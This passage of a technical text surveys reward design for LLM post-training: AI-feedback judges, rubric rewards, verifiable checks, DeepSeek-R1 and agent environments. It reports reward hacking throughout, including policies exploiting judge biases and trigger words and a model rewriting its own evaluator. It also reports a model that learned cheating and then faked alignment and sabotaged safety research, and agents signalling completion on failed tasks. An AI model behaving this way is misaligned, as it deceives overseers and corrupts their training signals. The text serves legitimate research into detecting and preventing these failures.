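Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a cleaner test at Google. They trained the same small model twice in the same way, once on human comparisons and once on comparisons by a larger model. For summaries, people preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to the starting model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human feedback 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. On prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, 88% of answers were harmless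 after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback, and 64% for the starting model. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

The labeling model's choice depended partly on which answer came first, especially when the model was small, so Lee and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

They also tried removing the reward model. The judge gave a probability to each rating from 1 to 10 for a new answer, and the reward was based on the probability-weighted average. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 50%, 8 a probability of 30% and 9 a probability of 20%, the average is 7.7, which becomes 0.49 on a scale from −1 to 1. Unlike a reward model, the judge needs no retraining as the policy changes. When the same small model supplied the feedback for both methods, people preferred the directly scored policy's summaries to those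 of the policy trained with a reward model 60% of the time.

Judges used without further training tend to be less accurate than reward models. In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model picked the preferred answer 52% of the time when it chose directly, barely above chance, and 68% of the time when it reasoned first. Conventional reward models and the best trained judges both reached about 73–74% on data similar to their training data.

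Later work trained the judge itself by reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that this raised the accuracy of a creative-writing judge from 60.0% to 83.2%, while training the judge to imitate a larger model's reasoning reached only 64.7%. The labels came from another model judge, which agreed with vote-based labels on 79% of story pairs, so the 83.2% measures agreement with that model rather than with readers.

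Judges can also use more compute per answer. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), a 27-billion-parameter judge writes principles for each question and critiques the answers. It repeats this several times, and then a vote sets the reward. The paper found that repeated sampling could improve scoring more than using larger models, with up to 671 billion parameters.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

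A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt or one kind of task. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Lambert describes rubric rewards as a later use of the judging methods developed for AI feedback, one that extends reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers.

Suppose the prompt asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The rubric gives 5 points for naming the interaction, 3 for listing the warning signs and 2 for advising the user to ask a pharmacist. A fourth criterion, with a weight of −4, applies if the answer cites an invented source. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

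$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion applies and 0 if not. An answer that names the interaction, mentions the pharmacist and invents a source scores (5 + 2)/14, or 0.50. If the answer doesn't invent a source, it earns another 4 points and scores 11/14, or 0.79.

The penalty's effect depends on how often the judge detects the fault. Suppose an invented source makes a list of warning signs look complete and earns the answer the 3 points for the second criterion. If the judge always detects the invention, the answer loses 4 points, for a net loss of 1. If the judge detects it half the time, the average penalty is 2 points, for a net gain of 1. Inventing the source raises the average reward whenever the detection rate is below 75%.

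GRPO also changes how the weights affect training. If the answers in a group differ on only one criterion, dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight, so weights of 1 and 5 produce the same update. Weights matter when several criteria vary within a group. If all the answers meet a criterion, or all miss it, that criterion doesn't affect which answers get a positive advantage.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested the method at Scale AI on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. Language models wrote the rubrics, usually from a reference answer. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric's criteria include using the right formula, recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and explaining why the doctor should correct only part of the deficit at first.

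The best rubric method improved on a judge that gave each answer one overall score from 1 to 10. The gain was up to 31%, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In this method, the judge read the rubric and then chose a single overall score, which worked better than adding up the weights.

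A smaller experiment, trained and tested on separate parts of HealthBench, helps explain the gain:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 23.9% |
| One overall score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

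A reference answer added about 8 points, as did a rubric written without one, and combining them added 12. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains, in either form.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the HealthBench gain may reflect the judge's errors. The smaller gain on GPQA is harder to explain this way, because that test has known answers.

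### The policy as judge in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the training of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it dropped scalar reward models, prepared training data with rubrics, and used a generative reward model to score rollouts. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning trains its ability to judge alongside its ability to answer.

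DeepSeek argues that the model's reasoning ability carries over to its scoring, so the scores are robust and only a small, diverse set of human labels is needed. But in describing the method, DeepSeek doesn't report the model's accuracy as a judge, compare it with a separate judge, or say how many human labels it used. Benchmark scores for the finished model can't substitute for this evidence, because DeepSeek built that model by distilling more than ten specialists.

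Sharing one network also means that an error in what the model has learned can affect both the answer and its grade. The human labels provide some outside correction, but how much depends on their number and coverage, which the account does not give.

### Errors by the judge

A rubric score can rise without the answers improving, either because the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two causes.

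They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The runs in each field differed only in the judge, which was either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), used only for evaluation, graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any gap between the panel's score and the training score came from the judge, not the rubric.

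Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge and field | Agreement with panel before training | Share of new credits rejected by panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
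| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria. The share in the table is much higher because it covers only verdicts that have just changed from "not met" to "met". Some of these changes are real improvements and others are new errors by the judge, but training reinforces both. Late in the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the policy's apparent improvements were not real by the panel's standard. The share rose by about the same 25 points for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

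HealthBench scores, assigned by yet another model, diverged in the same way. When the weak judge supplied the training reward, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of the earlier gain, while the reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the score reached about 0.32 and stayed there.

Most of the errors were simple. In 36% of 53,447 cases, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, for example by giving a dose without the required reason. In 35%, it credited the answer with something the answer had not stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that these errors are common to model judges.

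Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge to test whether they cause reward hacking. In one run, any answer that praised itself earned an extra 0.5. The policy learned to exploit the added bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, so that ordinary training made the feature more frequent before the policy began to exploit it.

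Training on medical prompts with a clean judge raised a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the judge had the self-praise bias, the score fell to 36.1. In another run, the same bias cut an instruction-following score from 31.7 to 23.7. Yet that model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a model judge, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without the bias. A test with a model judge can therefore miss the damage, perhaps because its judge gives higher scores to the same features.

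### Gaps in the rubric

A better judge can't penalize a fault that no criterion covers. To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it.

The judges without the rubric also rated several general qualities from 1 to 7. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers became 2.8 times as long. Overall quality fell in all four main runs, though much less with the strong judge than with the weak one.

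This likely happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a warning or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics the researchers examined, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be wrong, padded or off topic. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether rebalancing the weights would fix the problem.

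HealthBench has the same imbalance, with about 76% of its weight on presence. This explains how the model's HealthBench score could rise while judges without a rubric thought its answers had become worse. The imbalance also makes the 31% gain in *Rubrics as Rewards* harder to interpret as a gain in overall quality.

The judgements made without the rubric have limits too. The judges were all models, and they were told to rate conciseness and pay special attention to factual errors. A reader who wants a thorough answer might mind the extra length less. The drop in factual correctness is more worrying, because few readers would accept less accurate medical advice in exchange for broader coverage.

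### Repairing the rubric or limiting the damage

One remedy is to look for gaps in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In the paper's method, one model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault, and another confirms that the fault is real. A third revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

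Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best earlier method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so the gain came from better criteria.

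Policies trained on the repaired rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons. A 7-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 30.2% using the unrepaired rubrics. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. A model must confirm each fault, so faults it can't recognize remain in the rubric.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but hides a random 30–50% of its criteria at each step before computing the reward. It hides the same criteria for every answer in a group so that the scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing on the steps when that criterion is hidden.

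GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tracked quality on prompts from other benchmarks. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model showed the same rise and fall in quality seen with reward models. On difficult medical prompts, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping 60% in medicine did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

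Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and this version did better in both fields and at every model size tested.

Dropout mostly slowed the decline and did little to raise the peak. In science, the model trained without dropout scored 67.5% at its best checkpoint, 10 points above the later average with dropout. Stopping at the best checkpoint would therefore have helped more than dropout, but finding that checkpoint required a judge that cost 20 times as much per token. Because the stronger judge also graded with rubrics, these tests provide little evidence about faults that rubrics leave out.

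Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They sample answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows while the policy is learning to do what the rubric asks. Under the weak judges, it stopped narrowing or began to widen partway through training. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

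Rubric training may have partly taught the model to include unprompted what it could already include on request. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science by the panel's standard, higher than any trained version scored without it. But a rubric can supply facts as well as instructions, such as the dose in the bicarbonate example, so these scores don't show that the model already knew everything it wrote.

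## Verifiable rewards

With a model judge or a rubric, the verdict depends on how a language model reads the answer. A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check that a computer runs, such as a comparison with a known answer, a suite of software tests or a proof checker. In its simplest form, an answer y to a prompt x earns a set amount α if it passes and nothing otherwise:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } y \text{ passes the check for } x\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

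The check stays the same throughout training.

Under this definition, a verifiable reward can still be inaccurate or reward behavior that developers don't want. Suppose the answer to a mathematics problem is 1/2, and the check compares the model's final answer with that exact text. The reward is verifiable because a check exists, but the check wrongly rejects "0.5". Better software would fix that error, but the check would still give full marks for a lucky guess, and developers don't want mathematics problems to teach a model to guess.

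### What each check can miss

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The final answer equals the reference answer | Correct answers in another format, errors in the reference, bad reasoning |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | Faults on all other inputs |
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | A formal statement that differs from the intended problem |

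Answer matching fails mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based matchers accept are correct, but the matchers accept only 86–93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35–58% of correct answers. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on configuration. Four configurations of widely used matchers accepted from 54% to 95% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Matchers also accept some wrong answers. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

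A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, so a weak suite can accept a program that fails on other inputs. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80-fold, measured pass@k fell by as much as 19–29%. In an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bug reports, an automated attacker found an incorrect fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled. Adding tests written by a model can cause correct fixes to be rejected. In the same audit, 62% of such tests were defective and rejected the reference fix.

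*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a more careful way to build tests for programming-contest problems. A model wrote programs that generate test inputs. The developers discarded tests that known correct solutions failed. From the rest, they kept those that exposed faults in known wrong solutions.

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a small program, the kernel, can check every step of a proof. The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the problem's author meant. If a faulty translation into Lean assumes that x is both above 3 and below 2, every claim about x has a valid proof. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks with 4,833 findings, including statements with contradictory assumptions and statements that nobody could prove. Lean also can't check a proof without a formal statement. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's mathematics data because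 their correctness is hard to determine.

### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and presented it as a simplified form of earlier work that had trained models on correct answers or on the results of running code. They trained the policy using PPO with a KL penalty, giving a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The 29,946 prompts (about three times the number given in Lambert's textbook) came from two sets of mathematics problems and a set of instructions with checkable output constraints.

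The gains were modest. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 42.0% to 43.7%. The average over all tests rose from 64.4 to 64.8, but the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, gained more on MATH, rising from 59.9% to 67.3%. Lambert and colleagues found that adding a reward model's score to the check made the results noisier. Using a fixed check did not prevent over-optimization. When the KL penalty was weak, the policy drifted further from the starting model and its average score usually dropped.

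DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base using only RLVR, with no supervised fine-tuning. The reward gave equal weight to correctness (a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests) and to placing the reasoning between a pair of markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long runs. Each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

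On AIME 2024, an American high-school competition whose answers are whole numbers, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers brought it to 86.7%. (An early account, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), gives 71.0% for the first of these results; 77.9% is the figure in the revised paper.)

The answers also grew steadily longer, to hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning. The reward did not depend on length, but if answers that include a second attempt or a check of the result are right more often, the updates make such answers more common. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in the model's reflections. DeepSeek attributes the growth in length solely to the model's own adaptation. But the length limit also mattered, because both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled it to 65,536 tokens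 at step 8,200.

R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed English and Chinese within one answer, and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek-R1 therefore went through more stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of readable, conversational examples of reasoning, which DeepSeek calls cold-start data.
2. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language.
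3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning samples, mostly correct answers from the stage-2 model, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. Reinforcement learning with checks for reasoning tasks and reward models for general ones.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
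| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

The first stage lowered the AIME score by 19 points, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. On GPQA, the finished model still scored below R1-Zero. Usability came mainly from the other data and the reward models. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

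### Checker errors on hard problems

Suppose the policy answers a hard question correctly 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every correct answer plus 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the checker rewards all 100 correct ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so 83% of the rewarded answers are wrong. On a question that the policy gets right half the time, fewer than 5% of the answers rewarded by the same checker are wrong. A checker's reliability on easy questions is therefore weak evidence of its reliability on hard ones. To reduce the share of rewarded answers that are wrong to 10% on the hard question, the checker could accept only about one in 900 wrong answers.

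In groups of 16, about three-quarters of the groups that produce any update contain no correct answer at all.

The effect of this on training depends on what the wrongly accepted answers have in common. If the checker errs at random, a correct answer earns 1 on average and a wrong one 0.05, so training still favors correct answers. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy is right 99% of the time. If the checker instead errs by accepting any answer that contains a certain phrase, and 5% of wrong answers contain it, those answers earn as much as correct ones. The best policy then keeps the original ratio of about five such wrong answers to each correct one, so 83% of its answers are wrong even though its reward is nearly perfect.

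For random errors, the relevant quantity is J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers and ρ⁻ is the rate at which it rejects correct ones. In the example, J is 0.95. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes how these errors affect learning. According to Gupta and Joshi, the theory predicts slower learning when J is positive, none when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative, and experiments on code matched these predictions. At the same J, accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting correct ones.

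### Experiments with noisy checks

Some models tolerate a great deal of random error. Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when they flipped 30%. (Even random rewards raise some Qwen models' scores, which complicates any claim about what the reward taught.)

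Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that wrong answer keys hurt training. Earlier work had reported that a model trained entirely on incorrect answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers, but eight of the 20 "incorrect" answers Zhu and Kang checked were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the software had failed to recognize an equivalent form. They removed 16.4% of the dataset and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. The model trained on truly wrong keys scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained on clean keys, and about the same as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When half the keys were wrong, five algorithms designed to handle noise did no better than plain GRPO.

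The wrong answer keys in that experiment were the model's own mistakes. Each time a question comes up, such a key rewards the policy for a mistake it already tends to make. Average reward was 149% higher on the wrong keys than on the clean ones.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct keys with each model's most frequent wrong answer, and found more tolerance of errors. Up to 30% wrong keys made little difference in most settings. Qwen tolerated 70% on mathematics and science, but Llama got worse at 50%, as did Qwen on graph problems. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points at only 10%, so part of the disagreement is about how small a loss must be for training to count as robust. Zhu and Kang also tested natural errors in a sample of 600 database questions with human-written answers. They had to correct 372 of them, and training on the uncorrected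 version lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

Checker errors that depend on a trigger behave as the phrase example predicts. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi also cover, trained a model on arithmetic tasks with a checker that accepted wrong answers if they contained a chosen word. When the trigger was "python", true accuracy collapsed to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word, true accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage grew with how often the policy already produced the trigger and how much reward the trigger added. With a trusted checker on every tenth step, runs that would have stalled were only delayed, but preventing collapse required the trusted checker on every second step.

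### Right answers from wrong reasoning

DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess earns the reward 12.5–25% of the time. The checker makes no error when it accepts a lucky guess, since the chosen option is correct. Rewarding the guess is an error only if the developers wanted sound reasoning, which an outcome reward doesn't measure.

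Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested what happens to the reasoning under such rewards. Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning, cuts the reasoning off after each token k and asks how likely the model then is to give its final answer. Call that probability p_k, and call it p_T after the full reasoning of T tokens. The score is

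$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(p_k\,\|\,p_T\big)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If the model is 90% likely to give its answer from the first token of reasoning onward, and that never changes, the score is zero and the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

For the second measure, sufficiency, another model receives the reasoning with the answer deleted. It predicts the answer twice from this reasoning, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the predictions match and 0 otherwise.

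Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. Causal importance fell on 19 of these tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The researchers then trained separate models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, these models did about 5 points better on average than the ones that reasoned. On the other tasks, the reasoning models did 18 points better. So the first group of tasks may not need written reasoning, at least for this model, and the reward gave it no incentive to write reasoning that mattered.

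Two remedies helped. The first, used on eight tasks with scores near zero, was to fine-tune the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, causal importance ended near 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency near 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy also improved. The second was to add one of these two scores to the reward, which generally raised both scores and left accuracy about the same.

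Reasoning that refers to "the given matrix" without copying it out can fail on the sufficiency score, even if it is clear to someone who has the question. Yu and colleagues found that the gains from the second remedy remained after they removed restatements of the question. The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and it is unclear how far the result extends to models like R1 on problems too hard to answer immediately.

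### Passing the tests without solving the task

A function meant to sort any list can pass three tests by storing three sorted lists. Helff and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR did something similar on logic puzzles that ask for a general rule. The checker tested only whether the rule labeled the given examples correctly, and the models learned to list each example's label instead of stating a general rule. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. A stricter checker, which tested whether a rule still worked on an equivalent version of the puzzle, kept the reward aligned with true performance.

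Weak tests don't always lead to gaming. When Zhang and colleagues trained on Python problems whose tests had known gaps, the training reward was about 8 points too high, but accuracy on separate problems was nearly unaffected, and acceptances of wrong solutions did not increase over 800 steps. The policy apparently never found a trick that worked across problems. Gaming is easier when the policy can edit the grader. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the small model Phi-4-mini ended up rewriting its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and actually solved 1.2% of problems. Gupta and Joshi report that hacking can also pass from one model to another. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on example solutions, only 1.2% of which involved hacking, and two of the models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

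In November 2025, Anthropic reported that this sort of cheating can affect behavior well beyond coding. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's own training program where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to pretend to share its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and try to sabotage safety research in unrelated tests. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts fixed its behavior in conversation but not in tasks where it acted on its own.

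More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. A less obvious remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its bad behavior elsewhere mostly disappeared. A plausible explanation is that the model no longer learned to associate passing the tests with breaking the rules. The researchers designed the experiment to make cheating likely, so it shows what learned cheating can lead to but not how often ordinary training produces it.

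### Free-form answers

Many questions have a known answer that people can phrase in many ways. A learned answer-matcher is a language model that decides whether an answer agrees with the reference. TinyV, a matcher with 1.5 billion parameters, checks only answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that it added 2.6 to 2.8 points to the trained model's accuracy and 6% to the time per step. A more accurate matcher may not improve the trained model much. xVerify was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

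A frozen matcher counts as a fixed check under the definition, but it has the weaknesses of model judges. Zhao and colleagues found that some model judges would approve an answer consisting of a single colon. Li and colleagues trained models against a judge that returned yes or no, and 5 of 10 runs collapsed on MATH problems, mostly into empty answers. Fine-tuning the judge on the tricks that had fooled it prevented these collapses, but a new search found other tricks that still worked on 9–31% of attempts.

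Likelihood-based rewards drop the matcher. The policy writes its reasoning z, and the reward is the probability it would then give to the reference answer y*:

$$r=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

VeriFree rewards reasoning by the probability that the policy will write the reference answer after it. If that probability is 30%, the reward is 0.3. Exact matching would give a reward of 1 in 30% of samples and 0 in the rest, so the two rewards are equal on average when only one wording is correct, but VeriFree avoids the randomness of sampling the final answer. Long answers can get low rewards even when each token is likely, because the token probabilities are multiplied together. Twenty tokens at 90% each give only 12%. A related method, RLPR, uses the average token probability instead, which here is 90%. On general questions, RLPR's score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the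 time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a model-based one.

Strictly speaking, a likelihood reward isn't verifiable, because the score for the same reasoning changes as the policy's weights change. The loop isn't closed either, since the reference answer comes from outside it. The main weakness is that the reward undervalues correct answers worded differently from the reference. If the reference is "heart attack", reasoning that leads the policy toward "myocardial infarction" gets too low a score. Adding equivalent answers to VeriFree helped only slightly.

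## Environments for long tasks

A model can finish a mathematics question by answering it, but fixing a program or changing a hotel booking takes many actions, each of which can change what the model faces next. To train a model on such work, developers build an environment consisting of a task, tools, a state that the tools can change, and a grader.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a system for testing and training agents, which are models that act through tools. In one example, a traveler played by another language model wants a hotel room away from elevators and ice machines, and gives the booking reference only if the agent asks for it. The task consists of this request and the travel company's policies. The tools are functions for looking up and changing bookings and support tickets. The state is the company's records, which initially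 show a booking with no special requests and an open ticket. When the conversation ends, the grader checks whether the booking contains the preference and the ticket shows the right resolution.

A question with a checked answer has a task and a grader, but no tools and no environment state for the model to change. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes this as a degenerate case of multi-turn interaction, because the environment gives no feedback along the way. When a model runs a wrong command, it often gets an error message it can respond to, which doesn't happen when it makes a wrong step in algebra.

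A benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring models. Some benchmarks, such as Microsoft's 507-task ThinkingBox-Bench, consist of environments. Developers have to keep a benchmark's tasks out of training, or its scores no longer measure how well a model does on new tasks.

Every attempt at a task must start from the same state because GRPO compares the attempts with one another. If one attempt found a ticket already closed by another, the difference in their rewards would be a poor measure of which actions were better. ThinkingBox starts fresh server processes for each attempt and shuts them down afterward.

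### A software repair from start to finish

Suppose a function in a date library counts the days between two dates, and its result is one day short whenever the period includes February 29.

1. The training system makes an isolated copy of the code as it stood before programmers fixed the bug. The policy receives the bug report, a command line and a file editor.
2. The policy searches for the function. The output, a list of files and line numbers, becomes part of the text from which it chooses its next action.
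3. It runs the function on January 1, 2024, and January 1, 2025, and gets 365 instead of 366.
4. It changes the function to add a day whenever the first date falls in a leap year. It then runs the library's existing tests, and one fails, because the period from March to April 2024 is now a day too long.
5. It changes the function again, adding the day only if the period includes February 29. The existing tests pass, and the policy submits its work.
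6. The grader adds tests that the policy has never seen and runs the full set. The tests for the bug must now pass, and the tests that passed before must still pass. Both conditions hold, so the reward is 1.

The reward comes only in the last step. The failed test in step 4 helped the policy during the attempt but carried no reward. The policy doesn't see the hidden tests, and the reward affects it only through the later change in its weights. The trainer leaves the tool output, which the policy didn't write, out of that update. The policy's own tokens all have the same advantage, so the faulty edit in step 4 gets as much credit as the correct one in step 5.

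### What the grader should check

An agent's own account of its work is a poor basis for a reward. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* analyzes 121,680 attempts by 12 models, of which 79,853 failed. In 67% of the failures, the agent had called a tool that changes records, received no error from its last tool call, and ended with a message that signaled completion. A grader that relied on these signs would have rewarded about 53,700 failures, more than the 41,827 real successes.

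The records differed from the expected result in 99% of failures. In 43%, the agent had made a change that nobody asked for, and in 25%, it had left out a required change.

Checking the agent's path has the opposite problem, because it can reject good work. A test that requires four tool calls in a fixed order fails an agent that skips an unnecessary lookup. ThinkingBox mostly checks the final records, regardless of the path. For a minority of tasks, it also asks a model judge a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent told the traveler that the quiet room was subject to availability. The agent can phrase this in many ways, so no database field captures it. An attempt earns 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise.

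Partial credit would give the policy more to learn from when full successes are rare, but it can reward doing nothing. In another ThinkingBox task, a traveler asks for a room change that needs a manager's approval first. Suppose a grader gave a quarter of the reward for each of four results: an unchanged booking, unchanged payments, a request for approval, and the right tag on the ticket. An agent that took no action would score 0.5, which is higher than the score of an agent that asked for approval and then changed the room and the payments anyway.

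### What length changes

Microsoft AI measured a million rollouts from one day of a production training run. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces the medians:

| Type of task | Duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
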